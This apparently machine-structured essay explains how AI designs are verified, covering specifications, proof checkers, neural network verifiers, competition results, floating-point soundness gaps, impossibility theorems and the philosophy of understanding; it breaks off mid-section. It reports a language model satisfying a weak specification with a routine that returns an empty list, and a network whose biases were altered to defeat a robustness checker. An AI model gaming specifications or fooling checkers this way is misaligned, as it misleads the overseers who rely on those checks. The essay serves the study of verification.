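# Proof and understanding in the verification of AI designs

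## Two ways to check an AI design

In engineering, verification means establishing that a design does what it should before anyone relies on it. Engineers have long had two ways to do this. One is to state the required property mathematically and prove that the design has it, using a computer to check the proof. The other is to learn how the design works well enough to judge it. For a short program, the two methods support each other. Artificial intelligence makes both hard, because the design is either a huge table of numbers that no person wrote or a program that an AI wrote faster than anyone could read it.

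### Learned systems and generated systems

The design here is the artefact that somebody has to check. A *learned system* gets its behaviour from numbers fitted in training. It is usually a neural network, which passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the weights, which are the numbers in that arithmetic, example after example until the outputs are good. A *generated system* is code, a hardware description or a plan that an AI wrote in a language people can read.

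No one chooses the weights of a trained network to mean anything, and the effects are visible even in very small networks. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two of these. Each takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and feeds them to three units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero. A last step combines the three results into one output. In the first network, the three sums are x₁ − x₂, x₂ and −x₂, and the last step adds the first two results and subtracts the third. The second result minus the third is x₂, whatever its sign, so the output is max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂. This equals x₁ if x₁ is larger and x₂ otherwise. This short derivation proves that the network computes the maximum and also explains why.

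The second network has the same shape, but its weights are numbers like 0.33, −0.1 and 1.03. Bollig remarks that it is less clear what this one computes, and gives three samples: inputs 3 and 2 produce 3.049, 4 and 9 produce 9.026, and 4 and 93 produce 92.79. Most people would guess that it approximates the maximum, but for −3 and −2 it produces 0.07, where the maximum is −2. All three weighted sums are negative, so all three units give zero and only a constant of 0.07 remains. One has to do the sums to find this out, because it isn't apparent from the nine weights. Practical networks can have millions of weights, and large language models have billions.

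Generated systems are hard to check because they contain so much code, although a programmer could read any single page of it. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a software product that a team at OpenAI built over five months without writing a line by hand. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote all of it, including the tests and documentation. According to a commentary on the project, also titled *Harness Engineering*, the product has passed a million lines of code. At fifty lines per page, that is over 20,000 pages.

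Reading may also be less reliable than it feels. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that language models produce code that looks right, compiles and passes a few tests, so its errors are harder to spot than those in hand-written code. He cites a study in which 15 professional developers judged AI-written code on benchmark problems. They were right about 40% of the time unaided, and 84% of the time when they used a tool to accept or reject sample tests. The study was small, but its problems were short, and a million lines of code will not be easier to judge.

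### Specifications, proofs, tests and interpretability

A *specification* is a mathematical statement of the property the design must have. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) defines a program's specification as the types of its inputs and outputs together with conditions, such as what the program may assume about its input and what must be true of its output. The specification does not prescribe how the program computes that output.

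A *formal proof* derives the specified property through steps that each follow a fixed rule. It covers every input the specification allows, even when there are infinitely many.

A *proof checker* is a program that goes through such a derivation and rejects it if any step fails. Its result doesn't depend on anyone understanding why the argument works or on who wrote the proof, which is a large part of the appeal for AI-written work. AI systems already produce mathematical proofs that pass a checker before any mathematician has followed them, and they do the same for code. Bursuc and colleagues gave off-the-shelf 2025 language models a specification and asked for a program plus a proof, a task they call *vericoding*. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The figure was 27% in Lean, a proof assistant that mathematicians also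 use.

*Testing* means running the design on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the right ones. It covers only finitely many inputs, so it can show that a design is faulty but usually can't show that it is correct. A quiz in Communications of the ACM presents a series of faulty programs, and a single failing input is enough to show that each is wrong. The quiz then presents a version that is supposed to be correct, and the reader has to find an argument instead.

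*Mechanistic interpretability* is the reverse engineering of a trained network into parts and steps that people can follow. The account of Bollig's first network, in which units pass x₂ through whether it is positive or negative, is a toy version of what researchers in this field hope to extract from large models. The equivalent for a generated system is reading the code to see how it works.

### A proved sorting routine that returns nothing

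Suppose a company wants a sorting routine. Its stated requirement is that, for any two positions in the output, the item in the earlier position is no larger than the item in the later one. An AI delivers a routine that ignores its input and always returns the empty list. It also supplies a formal proof that the routine meets the requirement, and the checker accepts the proof.

The proof is valid because an empty list has no two positions that could violate the condition. Sorting also requires the output to contain the same items as the input, but the specification leaves this out. Bollig's specification for a network that sorts m numbers includes both requirements. It requires yᵢ ≤ yⱼ whenever i < j, and a permutation π (a reshuffling of the positions) such that xᵢ = y_π(i) for every i. Anyone who read the company's routine would see the fault at once.

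Something very close to this happened in a task that Bursuc and colleagues set, which was to sort a list of whole numbers and remove the duplicates. A language model answered with a function that returns the empty list, and Lean accepted the proof that it met the specification. In this case the specification did mention the input. It required that a number x be in the result exactly when x is in the input and occurs once in the result. With an empty result, both sides of "exactly when" are false for every x, so the condition holds. Any sorted selection without repeats passes too: for the input 5, 3, 5 the specification allows [3, 5], [3], [5] and []. The repair is to split the condition in two, so that a number is in the result exactly when it is in the input and, separately, no number occurs twice in the result. The task file also contained a sample input with its expected output, in a comment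 that the checker ignores, and running the function on that sample would have exposed the fault.

This was not an isolated case. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and source of problems, and judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated from one language to another. They still regard these as valid tasks, though not the intended ones.

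The sorting case shows how such gaps arise. *The AutoProof Verifier*, a 2015 study of non-experts using an automatic verification tool, had student groups verify two sorting algorithms. Every group whose specification did not contradict itself could prove that the output was a sorted list. The hardest part of the exercise was proving that the output was a permutation of the input. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the requirement that was easier to prove.

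People can miss flaws in a specification even when it is much shorter than the code. In an example from Lahiri, GPT-4 wrote a two-line specification for finding the elements common to two lists. It required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that the result have no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but the empty list always satisfies it. An automated check found this gap by taking a known input with its correct output, altering the output, and testing whether the specification still accepted the pair. A proof would not have found it, because proof tools establish that a program meets its specification. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that these tools offer little help in judging whether the specification captures what its author meant.

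### A binary search that programmers understood

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half where the item cannot be, and repeating this on the other half. Searching a billion items takes about thirty looks. The program keeps two positions, low and high, and computes the midpoint as (low + high) / 2. Students learn this early, and the line hardly seems to need checking because it only averages two numbers.

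Many programming languages store a whole number in 32 bits by default, and the largest value that fits is 2,147,483,647. If low and high are both 1.2 billion, their sum of 2.4 billion does not fit. In Java it wraps round to −1,894,967,296. Half of that is −947,483,648, which is not a valid position in a list.

The binary search that Joshua Bloch wrote for Java's standard library had this fault. Bloch (2006) recounts in *Extra, Extra* that it was there for "nine years or so" before it broke someone's program. He had learned binary search from Jon Bentley, who proved a version correct and then tested it in his book *Programming Pearls* (1986). Bentley's version had the same fault, which went unnoticed for two decades.

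A May 2004 report in the OpenJDK (2004) bug tracker describes the Java fault, so at least one programmer had found it two years before Bloch made it famous. In the report, a program searches an array of 1,100,000,000 bytes for a value in the last place. The arithmetic is easy to follow by hand. The first five midpoints are correct. At the sixth, low is 1,065,625,000 and high is 1,099,999,999, their sum is too large by about 18 million, and the program tries to read position −1,064,671,149, the number in the error message. Tests had missed the fault because it needs an array of about a billion elements, which Bloch notes was inconceivable in the 1980s.

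Bentley had informally proved his program correct for ordinary whole numbers, which have no largest member, and for those numbers the midpoint line is right. *A survey of binary search* mentions numerous discussions since 2006 about whether the bug belongs to the algorithm or to the machine's integer type. Either way, the proof didn't cover the integers the machine used, which have a maximum value. Today's verification tools also differ in how they treat integers. Dafny, as Bursuc and colleagues note, works with mathematical integers, while Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, makes the programmer deal with overflow. A proof of the old midpoint line should therefore succeed in Dafny and fail in Verus.

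The fix is to compute low + (high − low) / 2, where no intermediate value exceeds high. Bloch had proposed a different line of code for C and C++, but a reader later pointed out that it still began by adding two signed numbers, and the C standard leaves the result undefined if that sum overflows. Bloch corrected the post in February 2008, twenty months after publishing it.

### What to prove and what to understand

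The two checks miss different faults. The checker passed the empty list because nobody had written down the requirement it violated, though a person glancing at the code would have noticed the problem immediately. People who understood binary search as well as anyone missed the error in the midpoint line because none of them was thinking about a billion-element array. A proof covers that array along with every other input, provided it models integers as the machine represents them.

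For a program of a dozen lines, it is sensible to use both methods and run some tests as well, which is roughly Bloch's advice. This gets much harder as designs grow. A reader can spot the empty-list case at a glance because the routine fits on a screen. Nobody can check a million lines that way, and someone looking at a trained network sees only numbers. Proof is also difficult for learned systems because there may be no specification to prove. Bollig gives the example of a classifier that should recognise dogs. It is extraordinarily hard to state mathematically which pictures show a dog, and anyone who could do so would probably not need the network. People can specify narrower properties, for instance that a small change to a picture does not change the answer, but a network can have that property and still misclassify every dog.

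When nobody can read the whole design, reviewers have to decide what must be proved about it and what somebody must still understand. That person may need to understand the claim, its proof, the mechanism inside the design, or the principle on which designs of that kind work. Some of these take far less reading than others.

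## What a formal proof establishes

A formal proof about an AI design M establishes that if assumptions A hold, then for every input x in a set X, the output M(x) satisfies the specification S. A proof checker confirms only that this conclusion follows from the assumptions. People have to judge whether A is true of the machine that runs the design, whether X contains the inputs that will occur, and whether S describes what people wanted. They can do this without following the proof, but they need to understand the claim.

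Bentley's proof of binary search relied on an assumption that is false for Java's integers, and the routine that returns an empty list satisfied a specification that was too weak.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes what a verifier usually has to prove about a neural network. The network turns one list of numbers into another, and the verifier must show that no input in some continuous set leads to an output in an unsafe set. The input set is most often a small neighbourhood of one known input. Suppose a network correctly labels a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture of a stop sign, and a verifier proves that the label stays the same if each of the 3,072 colour values changes by at most one step out of 255. Researchers call this property *local robustness*. The proof covers up to 3³⁰⁷² pictures (a number with more than 1,400 digits), far too many to test, but it does not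 cover a photograph of the same sign taken from a metre to the left.

A verifier may answer that a property holds, that it fails, or that the result is unknown. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as *sound* if every property it reports as holding is true, and *complete* if it reports every true property. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, so soundness is of little use without some completeness.

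### Bounding a small network by hand

Take a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, the same operation as in Bollig's networks. The claim to prove is that y ≤ 1.5.

The simplest method computes the range of each value in the network, one operation at a time. Both inputs lie in [0, 1], so x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], and h₁ and h₂ each lie in [0, 1]. Adding these ranges gives y ≤ 2, which does not prove the claim. The claim is still true, because y never exceeds 1. For y to reach 2, both hidden units would have to equal 1, which would require x₁ − x₂ to be both 1 and −1. Interval bounds allow this impossible combination because they track each unit's range separately, without recording how the units depend on each other.

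A tighter *relaxation* keeps part of that record. Write d for x₁ − x₂. As long as d is between −1 and 1, ReLU(d) lies between the lines d/2 and d/2 + 1/2. So h₁ is at most d/2 + 1/2, and h₂ is at most −d/2 + 1/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, the d terms cancel, giving y ≤ 1. Many tools do this with *zonotopes*, which are sets made by stretching, rotating and shifting a box. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains that zonotopes lose precision when a unit's input can be either positive or negative over X, because the verifier then has to approximate the unit. If the input keeps one sign over all of X, the unit is linear and the zonotope represents it exactly.

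*Case splitting* removes the approximation. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1, so y ≤ 1. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ is 0 and h₂ is x₂ − x₁, and the bound is the same. Plain intervals are enough once the verifier has made this split.

The sloping lines were enough to prove this claim without a split, but they fail if the network instead outputs m = (x₁ + x₂ + y)/2. This is the larger of the two inputs, so it is at most 1. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the true value of y is 0, but the lines allow it to be 1, and the best bound they give is m ≤ 1.5, which is too loose to prove m ≤ 1.2. The split proves m ≤ 1, because m = x₁ when x₁ ≥ x₂ and m = x₂ otherwise, and neither input exceeds 1.

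*Branch and bound* automates this procedure. The verifier first computes bounds that take little computation for the whole of X. If they are too loose, it splits the problem into cases, for instance by whether some unit's input is positive or negative, and bounds each case separately. It continues until it has proved every case, found an input that violates the property, or run out of time.

Someone who sees that y is |x₁ − x₂| knows which split to make. A search without this information tries units one after another, and n units can produce 2ⁿ cases. Suppose a network adds up fifty maxima like m, each over its own pair of inputs, and the claim is that the total is at most 60. With the sloping lines, each pair contributes 1.5 to the bound before the verifier splits it and 1 afterwards. The bound starts at 75, so the verifier needs thirty splits to lower it to 60. Each split doubles the number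 of cases, which makes 2³⁰, or about a billion. A person who knows that the network adds fifty separate maxima can prove m ≤ 1 for each pair in two cases, a hundred in all, and then add up the results.

Verifiers can also split the input ranges. In the two-unit network, halving both ranges gives four boxes, and interval bounds prove y ≤ 1 in each. This is practical for a few inputs, but halving the range of each of the stop sign's 3,072 colour values would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, therefore splits inputs for small networks and ReLU units for larger ones.

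### From aircraft advisories to language models

In 2017 Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a solver that represents a ReLU network as a system of linear constraints with an either-or choice at each unit. They applied it to ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to prevent aircraft collisions. Each network has five inputs describing the situation and 300 hidden units, so checking every combination of choices could involve 2³⁰⁰ cases, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

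Researchers still use these networks in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers that began in 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool scores by proving the property or finding a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 2,575 problems on the main track, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample.

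The tool won again the next year on a larger set of problems. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%, and proved the property in 1,982 of them. The tools had 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem.

Konstantin Kaulen's baseline entry, SuperSimple, shows roughly how much the splitting contributes, because it searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and lacked the winner's other refinements, so splitting may not account for the whole gap. Still, its simpler bounds failed to prove most of what the winner proved.

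Whether a score of 94% means the problem is nearly solved depends on what the properties are. The table lists some of the benchmarks Ladner and colleagues describe.

| Benchmark | Parameters | What a proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | Stability within a set of flight states |
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | 4,000 | A box around variants of one sentence, in a 30-number encoding |
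| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advisories over ranges of aircraft states |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One picture, each colour value changed by at most 1/255 |
| Indoor object recognition (MetaRoom) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | One view, with the camera moved by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | One photograph, with anything from one to all of its 150,528 pixel values changed |

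Most of these properties concern robustness near a given input. Exceptions include bounds on the error of a database index and a check that a predicted setting for a power grid respects the grid's physical limits. One benchmark, on safety certificates for control systems, covers a whole bounded state space, but its networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. A network's size is also a poor measure of how difficult the verification problem is. VGGNet-16 is by far the largest network here, but the property to be checked can involve changes to just one pixel of the input. The vision transformers are small because their proposers reduced the number of layers and replaced a standard component to make verification feasible. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

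Training a network to be provably robust does not remove the difficulty either. Kaulen ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems from six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. It left 2,994 unsettled, including 14% of the problems for one network. The network that did best on small perturbations classified 84% of test pictures correctly, but its certified accuracy, which counts only pictures with proven robustness, was 66%.

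Results for language models are more limited. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds the outputs of BERT-tiny, with 4.4 million parameters, and GPT-2, with 124 million, in tiny neighbourhoods of an input's internal representation. The method multiplies an error estimate by a safety factor. At a factor of 1.5, some results were wrong. Raising it to 2.0 eliminated the wrong results in a test of 450 cases but lowered the success rate at a radius of 0.002 from 54% to 40%. Choosing a factor because no error turned up in 450 cases is good engineering, but it provides test evidence rather than a proof. Even a full proof here would establish only that the predicted next word is stable near one input, not whether the model gives dangerous advice over a long conversation.

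### What else has to be correct

A proof depends on its *trusted base*, everything that must be correct for the result to mean what it seems to mean. This includes the verifier or proof checker, the axioms and definitions, the translation of the design into mathematics, and the machine that runs the design.

Verifiers have bugs like any other software. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. A newcomer called Agate gave 955 such answers, which its author blames partly on a last-minute bug in the code that reports counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and the winner gave one. These counts probably miss some errors. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but if a tool wrongly reports that a property holds, the mistake shows up only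 when another tool finds a counterexample. For this reason, one benchmark consists of problems with known answers, and another contains counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find.

Second place went to Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It settled 3,108 problems, and none of its answers were counted as incorrect. A verifier generated with AI now checks learned systems about as well as the best one that specialists have built over years. That record is good evidence that Vibecheck is reliable, but it comes from testing. In the long term, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. People would then have to trust only the checker and the statement of the problem, rather than a large verifier, whoever wrote it.

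Some tools use methods that cannot give proofs. Many complete verifiers pass the problem to a general-purpose solver, and Szász and colleagues note that these solvers may contain heuristics that break soundness. SobolBox, a competition entry, samples the input set and searches around the extreme outputs. Its developer describes its positive answers as "high-confidence but unsound", because an input that violates the property can lie between the samples.

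Proofs usually treat weights and inputs as real numbers, but computers round after each operation. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluates to 0 instead of 1. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee, and Szász and colleagues prove more generally that soundness for the real-number model does not imply soundness for the deployed network.

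How much this matters in practice depends on who made the network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) studies a robustness checker that has been formally proved correct. The checker uses a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast a network's outputs can change as its input changes. If the top class leads every other class by more than this constant times the permitted distance, no input within that distance can change the answer. For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at distances of about 0.000002 or less. Murray also searched the certified test images at the distances people use and found none.

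Murray then altered the biases, the constants that a network adds to its weighted sums, so that their effects nearly cancelled in real arithmetic but magnified the rounding errors. On handwritten digits the altered network was still 98.33% accurate, against 98.40% before, and the checker still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. On a harder set of colour pictures, he found one for 370 images, or 7.9% of those certified. The checker's proofs were still valid, because they concerned a network that computes with real numbers. This gap is probably acceptable to a company that trained its own network, but it is unacceptable to someone checking a network from an untrusted supplier. To fix it, Murray computes a separate limit on the rounding error over the whole neighbourhood of an image and requires the top score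 to lead by that much more.

The competition organisers encountered the same issue with honest entrants. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware. They scored the tools twice, once strictly and once allowing a tolerance of a millionth when checking whether a counterexample violates the property. The tolerance made more counterexamples valid, so more claims of proof counted as wrong, and SobolBox went from 55 incorrect answers to 437. For 2026, the organisers specified a single reference environment. This makes the scoring reproducible, but they concede that it cannot settle borderline cases for every implementation.

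The design can also differ from the M in the proof. A company may retrain the network after verification, compress its weights or load the wrong file. Comparing checksums catches these mistakes, but people also introduce mismatches to make verification easier. One VNN-COMP benchmark comes from a database index that uses several small networks and a switch to choose between them. Verifiers handle such a switch badly, so the proposers trained a single larger network to replace the whole arrangement. A proof about the larger network does not transfer to the original index. The drone benchmark also uses a small trained network to approximate the physics of the drone's motion, so the proof of stability depends on a model of the environment as well.

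Murray's own work shows what a person still has to understand when most of this is in place. He developed his theory with AI assistance in Rocq, a proof assistant, and audited the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems himself. Rocq checked the proofs. He lists the axioms, which concern standard properties of matrices. He also notes that the program that issues the certificates is a separate Python implementation without a formal proof.

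### What the impossibility results rule out

A theorem that some systems in a class cannot be verified does not imply that a particular system in the class cannot be, or that a system designed for proof cannot be. This applies to the three results that some writers cite to argue that mathematics itself prevents the verification of AI systems, because all three concern whole classes of systems.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is *NP-complete*. This makes it as hard as a large family of search problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. One of those problems is 3-SAT, which is deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "a or not b or c", is true. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark by Edoardo Manino that turns 3-SAT problems into networks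 with two hidden units for each variable and one for each clause.

In one network of that size, 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, a unit computes ReLU(b − a − c), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of all such units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Inputs could also take values such as 0.5, so two more units per variable compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which for x between 0 and 1 is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The second output is the sum of these differences. An input solves the logic problem if it makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that was fast and exact on every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem fast, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

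The theorem applies only if the method must handle every network, give exact answers, and stay fast in the worst case as networks grow. Some networks encode logic puzzles, but that doesn't mean a trained network does. The proof about the sum of fifty maxima took a billion cases or a hundred, depending on how it was organised. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network into one that computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify. Part of the difficulty therefore lies in how a network is written, and designers have some control over that. The theorem is still a reason to expect difficulty with a large network that nobody designed to be easy to verify. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness, so they stay sound but leave some questions open.

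Rice's theorem, published in 1953, concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. To prove this, suppose first that a program that runs forever and does nothing lacks the property. For any program P, we can build a new program that first runs P and then behaves like some program that has the property. The new program has the property exactly when P stops, so an algorithm that decided the property would also decide whether P stops, and Turing had shown that no algorithm can do that for every program. If the do-nothing program has the property, the same argument applies to the property's negation.

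Rice's theorem applies only to programs with unlimited time and memory. It does not cover feed-forward networks, which perform a fixed number of operations and always stop. Bollig proves that linear real arithmetic, a logic that can express many properties of ReLU networks, is decidable. Bollig also proves that a basic question about recurrent networks, which can run for any number of steps, is undecidable. The theorem does apply to the languages in which an AI writes code. It rules out a universal tool that sorts all possible programs into safe and unsafe, but a buyer can still reject every program that arrives without a proof. In work by Bursuc and colleagues, language models wrote programs together with proofs. They had to find only one provable program per task, which the theorem does not prevent.

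*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues for a limit on verification that holds regardless of computing power. Hasan encodes a single interaction as a string x that contains an input, the system's output and a policy. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, so repetitive strings usually have lower complexity than random-looking ones. Hasan assumes that compliant strings are plentiful, which implies that some have very high complexity.

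By his theorem, a sound formal system whose proofs a computer can list cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" for large enough n, where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. If it could, a program could go through all proofs in order, stop at the first one that ends in such a statement, and print the x it mentions. Apart from a fixed part, this program contains only the number n, which takes about log n bits, so for large n it is much shorter than n bits. But the system is sound, so no program that short can print x, which is a contradiction.

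Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant instances above a given complexity does not follow from the theorem. The theorem concerns the combined statement, which is unprovable because it includes K(x) > n. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that formal systems cannot prove such statements for large n, alone or combined with others. Nothing in the argument prevents a proof of P(x) alone. Suppose the policy is that a car's output must be either "brake" or "continue", the input is a noisy camera image of a million bits, and the output is "brake". The noise makes the string x very complex, and compliant strings are plentiful, as Hasan assumes, but proving compliance only requires checking the output. The same holds for any policy that a program can check on each instance, because a record of the check is a proof.

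Some policies have true instances that a given system cannot prove, such as a policy that requires the output to be a program that never stops. Showing this takes a different argument, one that doesn't depend on the complexity of the camera image. Hasan advises attaching a proof of compliance to each output and checking it. That is reasonable, but it can only work if P(x) is provable for the complex instances where his corollary rules out a proof.

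## What it is to understand a design

Someone who relies on a checked proof still has to judge whether its claim fits the machine and its surroundings, and that takes understanding. People are bad at telling whether they understand something, so a safety review needs a definition of understanding that lets an examiner test for it.

### Grasping what depends on what

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) starts by contrasting understanding with knowledge. A person can know that it is raining while knowing very little else about rain, whereas understanding concerns how things are connected. On a common view, a person who understands an engine grasps how its parts depend on each other and can anticipate how a change in one part will affect the rest. This is why a good mechanic can make sense of an engine they have never seen. James Woodward's theory of causal explanation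 (2003) rests on the same kind of question, about what would have happened if something had been different.

Bollig's network for the maximum of two numbers is small enough to try this on. It computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). A person who understands the network can predict, without running it, that deleting the third unit changes nothing when x₂ is zero or positive, and makes the output too high by |x₂| when x₂ is negative. For the inputs −3 and −2, the altered network gives 0 instead of −2.

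In *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values*, the philosopher of science de Regt (2018) argues that scientists understand a phenomenon by explaining it with a theory that is intelligible to them, meaning that they have the skills to use it fruitfully. *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a review of his 2017 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discusses one of his criteria for intelligibility, which is that scientists can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences qualitatively, without an exact calculation. For example, someone who sees that Bollig's network computes a maximum knows at once that a small rise in the smaller input doesn't change the output.

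De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, accept that because skills differ between people, intelligibility depends on context and can change over time. A company that claims to understand its design should therefore name who understands it, since the engineers may understand it when the official who approves it does not.

Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is anything more than a kind of knowledge. Kareem Khalifa, for instance, thinks the abilities involved in understanding are the ordinary ones that scientists use to test hypotheses. The disagreement matters little for verification, because an examiner can test the abilities either way. A workable definition is that a person understands a design to the extent that they can say correctly, without running it, what it would do on inputs they have not seen and after changes that nobody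 has made yet. By this definition, understanding comes in degrees and always has a range. A mechanic's understanding covers engines, but perhaps not the software that controls them.

### Epistemic opacity

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher who studied computer simulations, introduced the term *epistemic opacity* for the opposite condition. In his 2009 definition, which *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) applies to AI, a system is opaque to a person at a given time if they do not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. It is *essentially* opaque if they cannot come to know them. "Cannot" here means impossible in practice, given limits on time, money and computing power. Looking at each of GPT-2's 124 million parameters for one second would take a person about four years without sleep. Reading the million-line product that Codex wrote, at ten pages an hour, would take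 one person about a year of full-time work.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never settles which elements are relevant. If the elements are large, such as the simulated state of the climate at each point in time, scientists can know them, and the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. The same problem arises for a network, whose elements could be layers or single multiplications. Beisbart instead proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition fits networks better. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) points out that a trained network is fully transparent mathematically, since anyone with the weights can write down the whole formula. But people lack a way to read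 the formula as an account of how the parts contribute to the output. The person who spent four years looking at GPT-2's parameters would know every element and probably could not predict the model's next word.

Opacity has causes other than human limits. *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* attributes the opacity of simulations to developers who neglect good software practice and leave behind code that nobody can maintain. This explanation is at least partly right for generated systems, because a team can require an AI to write small modules with stated purposes and reject any code that doesn't comply. It explains less about a trained network, because no developer chose the structure of the computation.

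People can have good grounds to trust a design without understanding how it works. Scientists had good grounds to trust microscopes before they knew how the instruments formed an image, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) makes the same point about methods in general. People can establish this trust by checking results against things they can verify in other ways. That is reasonable for conditions like the ones they checked, but it gives much less assurance about rare conditions, or about a system that might behave differently under test.

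### Claim, proof, mechanism and principle

"Understanding the design" can mean any of four things, which a simple example can distinguish. Suppose an AI writes a routine that sorts four patients' records by urgency, with rank 1 the most urgent. The records start in positions 1 to 4, in order of arrival. The routine compares positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 3, then 2 and 4, and finally 2 and 3. It swaps the two records whenever the one in the lower-numbered position has the larger rank. The AI supplies a proof that the ranks always end up in rising order and that no record is lost. The proof checks each of the 24 orders in which four different ranks can arrive and adds a short argument for equal ranks.

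A hospital manager may understand only the *claim*. She knows that urgent patients come first and notices that the claim does not specify an order for patients with the same rank, but she does not know how the routine works.

A mathematician may understand only the *proof*. He follows all 24 cases and agrees that each ends in the right order. But the list of cases does not explain the idea behind the five comparisons, and he has never asked what the hospital needs when two ranks are equal.

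A programmer may understand only the *mechanism*. The first two comparisons order each pair. The third brings the most urgent patient to position 1, the fourth sends the least urgent to position 4, and the fifth puts the middle two in order. She can also see that the ranks 2, 2, 1, 3 come out as 1, 2, 2, 3, with the two patients of rank 2 in reverse order of arrival. She has not seen the proof, and she doesn't know whether this reversal is a fault because nobody has told her what the hospital promised its patients.

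A computer science teacher may understand only the *principle*, which is to sort small groups and then merge them by comparing their extremes. He has not read this routine, so he cannot say whether the AI applied the principle correctly.

People usually understand the principle of a learned system better than its mechanism. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that students in a first machine-learning class often write the training procedure themselves, but that the trained network's behaviour depends on too many factors for anyone to survey. Even the principle is only partly understood, since researchers know the training procedure well but know much less about why it produces the network it does. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that the learning process is itself opaque, and that it shows phenomena that would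 be unexpected on the standard view of optimisation.

### Four tests

The first test is to *predict* the design's behaviour on new inputs, and its value depends on which inputs are chosen. The manager can predict the routine's output for any four different ranks, because she knows the claim and it is true. Only an input with a repeated rank, such as 2, 2, 1, 3, distinguishes her understanding from the programmer's. To test whether somebody understands the mechanism, an examiner should therefore choose inputs for which a summary of the behaviour gives no answer or the wrong one.

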